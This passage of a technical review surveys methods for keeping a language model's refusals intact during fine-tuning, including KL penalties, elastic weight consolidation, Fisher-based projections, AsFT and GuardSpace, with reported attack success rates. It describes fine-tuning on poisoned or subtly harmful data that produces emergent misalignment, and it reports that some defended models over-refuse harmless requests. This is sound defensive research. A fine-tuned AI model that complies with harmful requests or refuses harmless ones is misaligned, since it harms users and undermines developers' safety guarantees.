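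Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, use a simpler version that multiplies each weight's gradient by a number that falls as its running diagonal Fisher value rises. Like ordinary preconditioning, this shrinks steps where the Fisher value is large, although they describe it as the opposite. The important difference is whether the matrix reflects old data or only the current task. After ten image tasks with ten classes each, their network averaged 27.3% accuracy, compared with 17.6% for replaying stored examples and 6.6% for plain gradient descent. Training on all the tasks together gave 67.8%. Their method also stores some old examples, so replay is a fairer comparison than plain gradient descent.

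Other recent papers, including *ONG* (2025) and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), combine a natural gradient for the new task with steps that avoid interfering with old ones. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a natural-gradient method on a language model's refusals. The evidence from small networks makes the idea plausible, but those networks didn't have billions of weights or produce answers hundreds of tokens long.

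### Trust regions and accumulated steps

A trust region is a neighborhood within which a training procedure relies on its approximation of the loss. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method, defines this neighborhood by limiting the average KL divergence between the model before and after an update. It computes a natural gradient step from the Fisher matrix at the current weights, then measures the actual divergence and shortens the step if the divergence exceeds the limit.

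Updating the Fisher matrix at each step helps with the saturation problem. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.99 and each step may cause a divergence of at most 0.0001 on harmful requests. The first step can lower the refusal logit by 0.142, but when the refusal probability is near one half, a step can lower the logit by only 0.028. If every step lowers the logit as much as the limit allows, the refusal probability takes about 97 steps to reach one half. It would take only 33 steps if the original matrix were used throughout.

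Recomputing the matrix therefore slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. The divergences of those 97 steps add up to about 0.01, while the divergence between the original model and the final one is 0.64. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the total divergence after many small steps in the same direction is far larger than the sum of their separate divergences.

Updating the matrix also takes a lot of computation. Martens describes how to multiply a vector by $F$ without building the matrix, using a linearized forward pass and an ordinary backward pass. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and solving for the natural gradient step requires several products. With ten products per step, training would need the equivalent of ten extra gradient computations on safety prompts for each weight update.

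*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* adapts the idea behind TRPO to training on given answers and reports that this limits drift while the model still learns the task. But like the task Fisher, a limit computed on fine-tuning data covers harmful requests only if the data includes them.

A limit on the total divergence from the aligned model would stop small steps from adding up to a large change. In the example above, a limit of 0.1 would keep the refusal probability at about 0.87 or higher. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) uses regions centered on the solutions to earlier tasks. It also treats quick recovery after a temporary loss as a benefit, but this is less useful for safety because a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals remains unsafe until someone retrains it.

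### Penalizing the divergence directly

A developer can limit total divergence without estimating a Fisher matrix by adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + c\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathcal{D}$ can contain task prompts, safety prompts or both. Such penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training needs something to keep the model from over-optimizing the reward.

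The KL penalty has no effect on the first step because its slope is zero at the aligned model. The slope grows as the model changes. For a model with only two possible answers, the slope with respect to the refusal logit is $p - p_0$, where $p_0$ is the original refusal probability and $p$ the current one. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, where the model is about to stop refusing, the slope has a magnitude of 0.49. At that point, a quadratic penalty based on the original Fisher matrix has a slope of magnitude 0.045, about 11 times smaller.

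The penalty also adds little overhead with LoRA. The original weights stay frozen, so the same model with its added matrices switched off can supply the reference probabilities in an extra forward pass. Applying the penalty to safety prompts also requires a forward and backward pass on them.

### Penalties on the fine-tuning data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples in each dataset. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

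| Penalty strength | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| No penalty | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The last column measures how well the model learned the behavior in the training data, even if that behavior was undesirable. At a penalty strength of 0.1, general misalignment fell by 91% and misalignment in the training domain by 46%, so the penalty didn't just slow all learning equally. But at 0.3, the model learned very little of the training behavior. Most results are from single runs, and the study reports both 2.2% and 3.0% for general misalignment after legal training at a strength of 0.1, so small differences aren't reliable.

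The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions even though it applied only to answers in the training domain. This may be because the same weight changes caused both kinds of misalignment, so limiting misalignment in the training domain also limited it on general questions. Benign fine-tuning may be different, because a model could learn to answer medical questions with little change in its output probabilities on those questions and still lose refusals elsewhere.

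The penalty's effect on useful learning depended on how unfamiliar the task was. Kaczér and colleagues made an arithmetic task in which symbols such as + and × swapped meanings. On the three versions with changed symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with a penalty of 0.1 reached 0% to 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalized model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one (44.6% versus 41.6%).

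In another experiment, reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty strength of 0.1. With a strength of 1.0, accuracy fell to 61.3%. A penalty strength that suits one task can therefore prevent learning on another.

Mixing carefully chosen harmless examples into the training data worked better by most of the study's measures. With 5% extra data, general misalignment averaged 1.0%, and the model learned the training domain as fully as it did without a defense. However, 13.4% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 1.3% under the KL penalty.

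### Penalties on safety prompts

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applied the KL penalty to a separate set of about 300 general examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, to protect the model's behavior elsewhere. Of the seven methods they compared, the KL penalty and a method based on preferences between pairs of answers gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical behavior and staying aligned on other questions. Adding the same examples to the training data slightly reduced general alignment.

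In a second experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also more likely to agree with wrong answers. The KL penalty helped, but removing the part of the task gradient that conflicted with the protective examples gave the best trade-off. The results varied widely across six random seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

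Protective examples reduced false agreement on questions about greatest common divisors only when the examples were also about greatest common divisors. A KL penalty on one kind of harmful request may likewise do little to limit changes in the model's responses to other kinds.

Safety prompts can be effective when the test prompts resemble them. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a KL penalty on 100 safety examples with a projection that removes conflicts between the task gradient and the safety gradient. When a quarter of the sentiment classification data was replaced with harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B led to unsafe answers to 53.8% of test prompts. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 37.5%, and *SafeGrad* reduced it to 4.2%, with a task accuracy of 93.9% compared with 94.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

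These figures reflect the penalty and the projection together, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed. The safety examples and the test prompts both came from BeaverTails, which probably made the test easier than one with unfamiliar kinds of requests. Neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Azarbal and colleagues compared the same penalty on task prompts and on safety prompts. Making that comparison on harmless data and measuring refusals would show whether developers need safety prompts or can limit change on task prompts alone.

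## Elastic weight consolidation as a safety penalty

A KL penalty on safety prompts requires running those prompts throughout fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead stores two numbers for each weight, its old value and an estimate of how strongly the old behavior depends on it. During training, the EWC penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, more strongly when the estimate is higher.

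### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose a model has learned to refuse from a safety dataset $\mathcal{D}_s$ and now has to learn from new data $\mathcal{D}_n$. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

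$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_s, \mathcal{D}_n) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_n \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_s) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_n)$$

The term $\log p(\mathcal{D}_n \mid \theta)$ is minus the fine-tuning loss, summed over the new examples, and $\log p(\mathcal{D}_n)$ doesn't depend on the weights. All the information from the safety data is in $\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_s)$, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. EWC approximates that distribution with a Gaussian centered on the old weights $\theta_0$. If $\theta_0$ is the peak, the slope there is zero, and with $N$ safety examples the curvature is about $N$ times the Fisher matrix:

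$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_s) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{N}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries $F_i$ and replace $N$ with an adjustable strength $c$, which most papers write as $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

If $L$ is an average over $M$ new examples, Bayes' rule implies a strength of $c = N/M$, which is 2 for 10,000 safety examples and 5,000 new ones. In practice, researchers tune $c$. With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty would be $c$ times half the squared Fisher distance, so EWC approximates a KL penalty of the same strength on the safety data.

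The original experiments used small networks. One network learned to classify handwritten digits several times over, each time with the pixels scrambled differently. With plain training, it forgot the earlier versions. A uniform penalty, which pulls every weight back equally, reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next version properly. With EWC, the network remembered the earlier versions and still learned the next one. On sets of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1 for human level, plain training never reached a total above 1. EWC scored much higher, but not as high as ten separately trained networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned slightly less well.

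Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single game. Noise did less damage when it was concentrated in weights with low Fisher values, so the estimates are informative. But noise restricted to directions with an estimated sensitivity of zero, which should have done no damage, did as much as the noise concentrated in low-Fisher weights, so some weights that EWC leaves free to change do matter.

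### Two weights that act together

The diagonal approximation can make the penalty too strict and too lenient at once. Suppose the refusal logit is a constant plus $u + w$, with both weights starting at 0. The full Fisher matrix has the same value $s$ in all four entries. The diagonal version keeps $s$ for each weight but drops the interaction between them, so in this case EWC penalizes changes to both weights equally.

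In this example, the new task's loss is half the squared distance between the model's weights and the weights ideal for that task, and $c \times s$ is 1. The table shows where training ends for two tasks.

| Ideal weights for the task | Penalty | Final $u$ and $w$ | Change in refusal logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 1$, $w = -1$ | Full matrix | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| $u = 1$, $w = -1$ | Diagonal | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
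| $u = -1$, $w = -1$ | Full matrix | −0.33 and −0.33 | −0.67 |
| $u = -1$, $w = -1$ | Diagonal | −0.5 and −0.5 | −1 |

Raising $u$ and lowering $w$ by the same amount doesn't affect refusals, but the diagonal penalty still blocks half of the change. Lowering both weights does reduce refusals, and the diagonal penalty allows more of this damage than the full penalty does. No single penalty strength $c$ fixes both errors. Doubling it would reduce the damage to 0.67, but the harmless task would then get only a third of the way to its ideal weights.

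A matrix built from one direction would be exact here. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses such a matrix in EWC for image generators. The safety spectra described earlier are concentrated, which suggests that a matrix built from a few directions might also work better than a diagonal one for refusals. No one appears to have tried this in a plain EWC penalty.

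### Tests on refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran the main safety test of EWC in *Unforgotten Safety*. They aligned the base version of LLaMA2-7B, which has no chat training, with 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics (GSM8K), movie-review sentiment (SST2) or Python code. They averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful prompts, with another language model as the judge.

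They compared EWC with five other methods from continual learning:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's final activations on the user's own data.
- A-GEM removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the gradient on stored safety examples.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores the aligned model's logits on safety examples and penalizes squared differences from them.
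- Refresh Learning trains on stored refusals and adds a brief unlearning step scaled by the inverse of the safety Fisher.
- MagMax merges models after training, keeping the largest change to each weight.

Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the task score, both in percent.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
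| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

EWC lowered the attack success rate on all three tasks, but it was the worst of the six methods on mathematics and had by far the lowest code score. The penalty looks too weak on mathematics, where the model learned almost as much as with plain fine-tuning but still had a high attack success rate. It looks too strong on code, where the model kept most of its refusals but learned less than half as much. The paper doesn't report the penalty strength or how it estimated the Fisher matrix, so a better-tuned EWC might have done better on either task.

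A 2026 workshop study, *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, found even less benefit. The attack success rate was 4.5% before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning raised it to 14% on medical data and 81% on financial data, while fine-tuning with EWC raised it to 9.5% and 78.5%. All the published rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 prompts. If so, EWC resulted in nine fewer successful attacks after medical fine-tuning and five fewer after financial fine-tuning, and chance could account for both differences.

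Three of the other defenses did worse than no defense on at least one dataset. Vaccine, which trains on perturbed embeddings, had rates of 99% on medical data and 94% on financial data. The study's own method, SAFT, searches for perturbations that increase the model's KL divergence from a frozen aligned copy, and trains the model to resist them. Combined with a penalty on activation changes in the most vulnerable layers, it had rates of 4.0% on medical data, 2.0% on financial data and 2.5% on code. Its code score was 78%, compared with 72% for plain fine-tuning. These are large improvements over EWC, but they come from the whole combination, so they don't show how much anchoring outputs instead of weights helps.

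### What the replay methods add

DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning all had safety examples during fine-tuning, equal in quantity to 5% of the task data. EWC had only its stored importance values, so part of the gap comes from access to data. LwF had no safety examples either, but still did far better than EWC on mathematics.

Another advantage of DER is that its penalty for a given fall in a logit doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.999 and the refusal logit falls by 1. The squared change in the logit is 1, but the true Fisher estimate of the divergence is only 0.0005. DER therefore penalizes the move toward compliance long before the output probabilities change much. It also compares the stored logits with the current model's, so it doesn't rely on an approximation around the old weights.

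Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the user's data with harmful examples. They left EWC out of this test because of its earlier results. The attack success rate was 76.7% to 86.9% with plain fine-tuning, 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM and 1.7% to 5.9% with DER. LwF's three rates were similarly low, but they are identical to those in the table for clean data, so the paper may have printed one set twice. With 20% harmful examples in the mathematics data, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. LwF matches activations only on the user's data, so it does little to preserve safety when that data is harmful.

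The safer models also refused more harmless requests. After training on the poisoned data, DER models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of prompts that merely looked harmful, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two forms of replay. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row, mixing in the same 500 safety examples each time. One version of each model trained on the written answers to those examples, while the other trained only to match the original model's logits on them, as in DER. For Mistral, training on the answers lowered the attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Matching the logits lowered the attack success rate by 5.4 points and raised those refusals by 5.1 points.

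Matching logits thus kept the model close to where it started, which is also what EWC is meant to do. Neither method is designed to improve a model that was already unsafe. The comparison also shows that a low attack success rate alone can make a defense look better than it is, and Alssum and colleagues don't report how often models trained with EWC refuse harmless requests.

### Correcting the importance estimates

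EWC is particularly weak at protecting confident refusals because it usually relies on the empirical Fisher, whose values are almost zero when the model is nearly certain of the target answer. In an extreme case, *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) found that computing the Fisher matrix after training had converged made the penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the training loss. The study fixed this by computing the matrix early in training, at the tenth pass through the data.

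A larger $c$ can make up for small values overall, but not for differences between prompts. Liu and Chang instead reverse the sign of every logit while computing the importance values, so that a confident correct answer looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) divides each example's contribution by the squared length of the loss gradient at the model's output, which removes the effect of confidence but keeps the gradient's direction. For the example with two possible answers, the table shows the weight on a squared change in the refusal logit under each correction.

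| Refusal probability | Empirical Fisher | Reversed logits | Normalized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 1 |

Wiest's version adds a constant to the divisor, set in the main test to 1% of the median squared gradient. If the median prompt has a refusal probability of 0.99, a prompt at 0.999 gets half the full weight and a prompt at 0.9999 gets about 1% of it, so the most confident refusals would still have almost no weight.

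Liu and Chang report very large gains on images from reversing the logits. In one test, a network learned 50 classes and then ten further groups of five, and its final accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with reversed logits. But when Wiest compared the methods on a different image benchmark, ImageNet-R, reversing the logits did slightly worse than ordinary EWC (56.9% versus 59.8%). Wiest's own correction improved accuracy there by 2.0 points in a held-out test (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

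On language tasks, Wiest found no clear difference between the normalized version and ordinary EWC. This is evidence against the idea that vanishing Fisher values explain most of EWC's weakness in language models. Refusals could be an exception, because an aligned model is often nearly certain of their opening words, whereas most long answers contain many uncertain tokens. No one appears to have tested either correction on refusals.

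Wiest's experiment with wrong labels may be more relevant to safety. When 5% of the labels in a small classification task were wrong, the mislabeled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher but only 5% after normalization. In a safety dataset, the equivalent would be a few harmful requests that the model usually answers. If the targets are refusals, those requests would have the largest gradients and could determine most of the penalty, even though the model never learned to refuse them.

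### LoRA, the fixed reference point and the strength

With LoRA, EWC can penalize the two thin matrices separately or penalize their product, which is the actual weight change. Separate penalties can understate that change, as in the earlier LoRA example. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the options on ten image tasks. Final accuracy was 83.0% with no Fisher matrix, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with a penalty on the product. It was only 83.9% when the Fisher matrix was computed once, on the pretrained model before any of the tasks. The penalty on the product needed 6 GB of extra memory, compared with 4 GB for separate penalties.

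The fixed reference point is a problem even when the parametrization is right. EWC's quadratic penalty uses the sensitivities at the old weights, which can be badly out of date by the time refusals begin to fail. *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out that EWC also penalizes every departure from the old weights, including those the new task needs, and proposes a penalty on internal features that tolerates small changes. Recomputing the sensitivities during fine-tuning would help, but it requires safety prompts, and a developer who has those could penalize the KL divergence directly.

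The errors also differ too much between prompts for any single strength to correct them. When a prompt's refusal probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the penalty based on the empirical Fisher has to be about 600 times stronger to equal the exact KL divergence, compared with 15 times for a prompt that started at 0.9. A strength that suits the first prompt would therefore be 40 times too high for the second.

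Published penalty strengths vary widely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for the Atari games. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested values from 0.01 to 10, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tested values from 1,000 to 40,000. Much of this variation comes from how each group scales its Fisher values.

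The strength of the penalty has a large effect on the outcome. In *GAIN* (2026), which adapted GPT-2 Large to a series of text domains, a strength of 1,000 gave a 24.1% improvement on new domains and 3.3% forgetting on old ones. At 100,000, the improvement on new domains was only 14.7%, but the old domains improved by 11.7%. Results at a single strength are therefore weak evidence of what EWC can do, and a fair comparison has to show the trade-off across a range of strengths.

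### A uniform penalty as the control

Even a successful EWC result wouldn't show that the Fisher values helped. Any penalty on moving away from the old weights keeps the model closer to them, and Kim and colleagues found that models that moved less tended to be safer. To isolate the contribution of the Fisher values, researchers need to compare EWC with a penalty that treats every weight equally:

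$$L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{c'}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

This penalizes the squared raw parameter distance, so the comparison is the training counterpart of testing Fisher distance against raw distance. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this comparison for refusals. Neither Alssum and colleagues nor the SAFT study reports it.

Results on other tasks, including the original digit experiments, favor the Fisher values. Li and colleagues found that EWC did significantly worse when they replaced the Fisher matrix with the identity matrix, which makes the penalty uniform. Shah and colleagues' matched comparison for merging models also favored Fisher weighting, but only slightly. These results don't settle the question for language models, where billions of weights act together and a diagonal Fisher matrix may miss most of what matters.

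A method can also be called EWC without using Fisher values. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, alternated between training on instruction data and on human preferences, and protected each group of weights according to how far it had moved in the earlier training. Their LLaMA2-7B model wrote better summaries than one trained in the usual two stages. This result isn't evidence for the Fisher matrix, because a group of weights can move far without much affecting the output.

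The two penalties also have to be equally strong, which can be defined in more than one way. One is to give every weight the average Fisher value. In the earlier model with weights $a$ and $b$, the diagonal entries for refusals are 9 and 0.0009, so the uniform penalty would hold $b$ about 5,000 times more tightly than EWC does. Mathematics depends on $b$, so the model with the uniform penalty would learn much less and look worse for that reason alone. It would be fairer to tune each penalty separately until the models reach the same task accuracy, then compare their refusals. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity* comes close to this design on a non-safety problem. It centers both penalties on the same old weights and uses a separate range of strengths for each. Ordinary weight decay can't stand in for the uniform penalty, because it pulls the weights toward zero instead of toward their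 old values.

A further control could shuffle the Fisher values among the weights of each matrix. The shuffled penalty would hold the same number of weights tightly or loosely, but would choose them at random. If it protected refusals as well as EWC did, then knowing which weights in each matrix matter would not have helped.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, built a Fisher penalty specifically for protecting alignment during LoRA training. They compute the eigenvectors of an empirical Fisher matrix and take the leading ones as the directions critical for alignment. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the LoRA update $\Delta W$ splits into a critical part $P\Delta W$ and a remainder. The penalty on the critical part is

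$$c_A\,\big\|F^{1/2}\,P\,\Delta W\big\|^2$$

where $c_A$ is its strength. Because it uses eigenvectors, this penalty can represent weights that act together. In the example with $u + w$, the leading eigenvector gives equal weight to $u$ and $w$, so the penalty would limit changes in their sum and leave harmless changes alone. The full method also has a penalty on the remainder and two terms that discourage overlap between the parts.

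Das and colleagues report that the method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little or no drop in task performance. They measured refusals and toxicity on DriftCheck, their own benchmark of 5,000 unsafe prompts and 5,000 safe ones. The safe prompts are mostly plain questions, such as which planet people call the Red Planet, so the benchmark would probably miss it if a model had started refusing borderline requests. The safety results come from one Llama 3 model, and the authors list sensitivity to the penalty settings as a limitation.

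It is also unclear why the penalty should protect refusals in particular. Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix with the gradient of the task loss, not of a safety loss, and describe large eigenvalues as a sign of relevance to the task. A matrix computed that way on medical data would identify the directions that matter for medical answers. But they report that even small movements along the leading directions reduced refusals on DriftCheck, which suggests some overlap with the directions that matter for safety. The same penalty might work better with a Fisher matrix computed from a safety loss, but they don't compare the two.

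Their main ablation adds the components one at a time but reports task accuracy, so it can't show how much of the safety gain comes from the Fisher term. The main comparisons are with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning, not with a uniform penalty. Part of their evidence on general forgetting is weaker still. They fitted a curve to the rise in loss on pretraining text and count a smaller fitting error (0.31 instead of 0.48 on scientific papers) as a sign of better retention, but the curve could fit the losses more closely even if the model forgot just as much.

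## Blocking updates along safety-relevant directions

EWC pulls weights back after they have moved. Projection methods instead remove the component along safety-relevant directions from each training step before taking it. A developer first finds a set of perpendicular directions, each of length 1, along which small moves change refusals most, and puts them in the columns of a matrix $V$. At each step, the training procedure computes the task gradient $g$ and replaces it with

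$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

The product $V^\top g$ gives the gradient's component along each direction, and multiplying by $V$ combines these components into the part of the gradient to subtract. As the damping shrinks, a natural gradient step with the safety Fisher approaches the same result.

Blocking slows progress on the task more when $g$ overlaps more with the blocked directions. If the overlap $c$ is the length of the removed part divided by the length of $g$, then $\|\tilde g\|^2 = (1-c^2)\|g\|^2$, and for a given small learning rate the loss initially falls $1-c^2$ times as fast. An overlap of 0.1 reduces initial progress by 1%, and an overlap of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

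### Directions from the safety Fisher

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, take their directions from a Fisher matrix. They fine-tuned chat models with LoRA on medicine, law and code in turn, using this procedure:

1. Compute an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer's LoRA parameters from 500 prompts with answers, and keep the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total sensitivity.
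2. During training, remove all or part of the task gradient's component along those eigenvectors. Add a KL penalty on the safety prompts, whose gradient bypasses the projection.
3. After each field, recompute the eigenvectors and merge them with the old ones.
4. Test refusals on 200 other harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data.

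The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after all three fields, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

For Mistral-7B, the safety score was 88.7 before fine-tuning, 39.2 after plain LoRA and 82.6 with SafeAnchor. The gain over plain LoRA is large, but the score is a poor guide to refusals because they make up only a third of it. The rest comes from TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and a test of social bias. The model that started at 91.4 must have scored at least 74% on TruthfulQA, but *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 37.2% for the same model. Different scoring rules may explain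 the gap.

The gains also come from projection, the KL penalty and the repair training together. The repair ran only three times in 15 rounds of training, so it probably contributed little, but the KL penalty could have contributed a lot.

Two details may weaken the projection. SafeAnchor lets through a fraction of the component it is meant to block, equal to $1 - 0.5\,\text{tr}(F)$, or zero if that is negative, where $\text{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues. A layer with a sum of 0.02 would let through 99%. Confident refusals have tiny gradients, which make this sum smaller, so the projection could be weakest for the models that refuse most reliably. The 500 examples also include harmless prompts with helpful answers. If those answers have larger gradients, the leading eigenvectors may protect helpfulness more than refusals.

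### Directions from the training history

*AsFT* needs no gradients on safety prompts. It subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's and calls the result the alignment direction $d$. It then adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\|\Delta W - P_d\,\Delta W\|^2$$

where $P_d$ projects onto $d$. This is the reverse of SafeAnchor's rule, because training can move freely along the chosen direction and pays for movement in every other one. It isn't a Fisher method.

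The argument for the penalty is that Llama-2 tolerates moves 13 times longer along $d$ than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and Gemma-2 tolerates moves 67 times longer. The study also found that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to $d$, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and concluded that the perpendicular directions are the dangerous ones. The small cosine is weak evidence for this, because nearly every direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to $d$.

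If $d$ is a single direction in weight space, an update with a cosine of 0.0006 has less than a millionth of its squared length along $d$. The penalty is then almost identical to a uniform penalty on raw parameter distance. The near absence of movement along $d$ would also explain why penalizing only that movement left harmful answers common.

AsFT reduced harmful answers in its own tests. When Llama-2-7B-Chat learned news classification from data with 10% harmful examples, the share of harmful answers was 4.0% with AsFT and 17.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was 84.3% for both. A variant that steered away from a direction found by training on harmful data gave 9.6% harmful answers.

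Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, retested AsFT on six models and found much larger losses in task performance. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals) fell from 20.8% to 5.3%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41.2% to 19.7%. Four of the other models lost between 6 and 33 points on their tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 4. A uniform penalty would cause losses like these if it were too strong.

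Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose that early training sets one persistent direction and that later fine-tuning tends to carry the model back along it. They offer this as a single explanation for several effects, including the loss of safety after harmless training and the return of abilities that developers had tried to remove. Their direction comes from the training history rather than a Fisher matrix, and blocking it would take only one dot product per step.

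The idea of reversion fits the steady drift in a danger direction that Wang and colleagues saw in all six of their benign runs. But reversion can't simply retrace the alignment step, because harmful updates would then have a clearly negative cosine with AsFT's $d$. One direction may also be too few, because Guo and colleagues' Fisher estimates suggested that about eight directions are significant for safety.

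### Directions that harmful prompts never use

GuardSpace, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, works from activations. It runs 520 toxic prompts through the aligned model and collects the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of $X$. It then computes the matrix $C = XX^\top$ (the activation covariance, without subtracting the mean) and builds a projector $P$ from the eigenvectors of $C$ with eigenvalue zero. These span the null space, the set of input directions that the prompts never use. The LoRA update becomes $BAP$, and because $PX = 0$,

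$$(W + BAP)X = WX$$

whatever values $B$ and $A$ take. GuardSpace also starts $B$ and $A$ from the 128 components of each weight matrix that matter least on a second set of harmful prompts, and adjusts the frozen weights so that the model's starting behavior is unchanged.

GuardSpace's constraint implies a Fisher distance of zero on the prompts it protects, although the method doesn't use a Fisher matrix. The dot product of an update $\Delta W$ with one token's gradient $\delta a^\top$ is $\delta^\top \Delta W a$, which is zero for every error signal $\delta$ if the input $a$ satisfies $\Delta W a = 0$. The constraint is stricter than a Fisher projection because it blocks changes whether or not they would affect the answer, but unlike the projection, it doesn't weaken when the model is confident.

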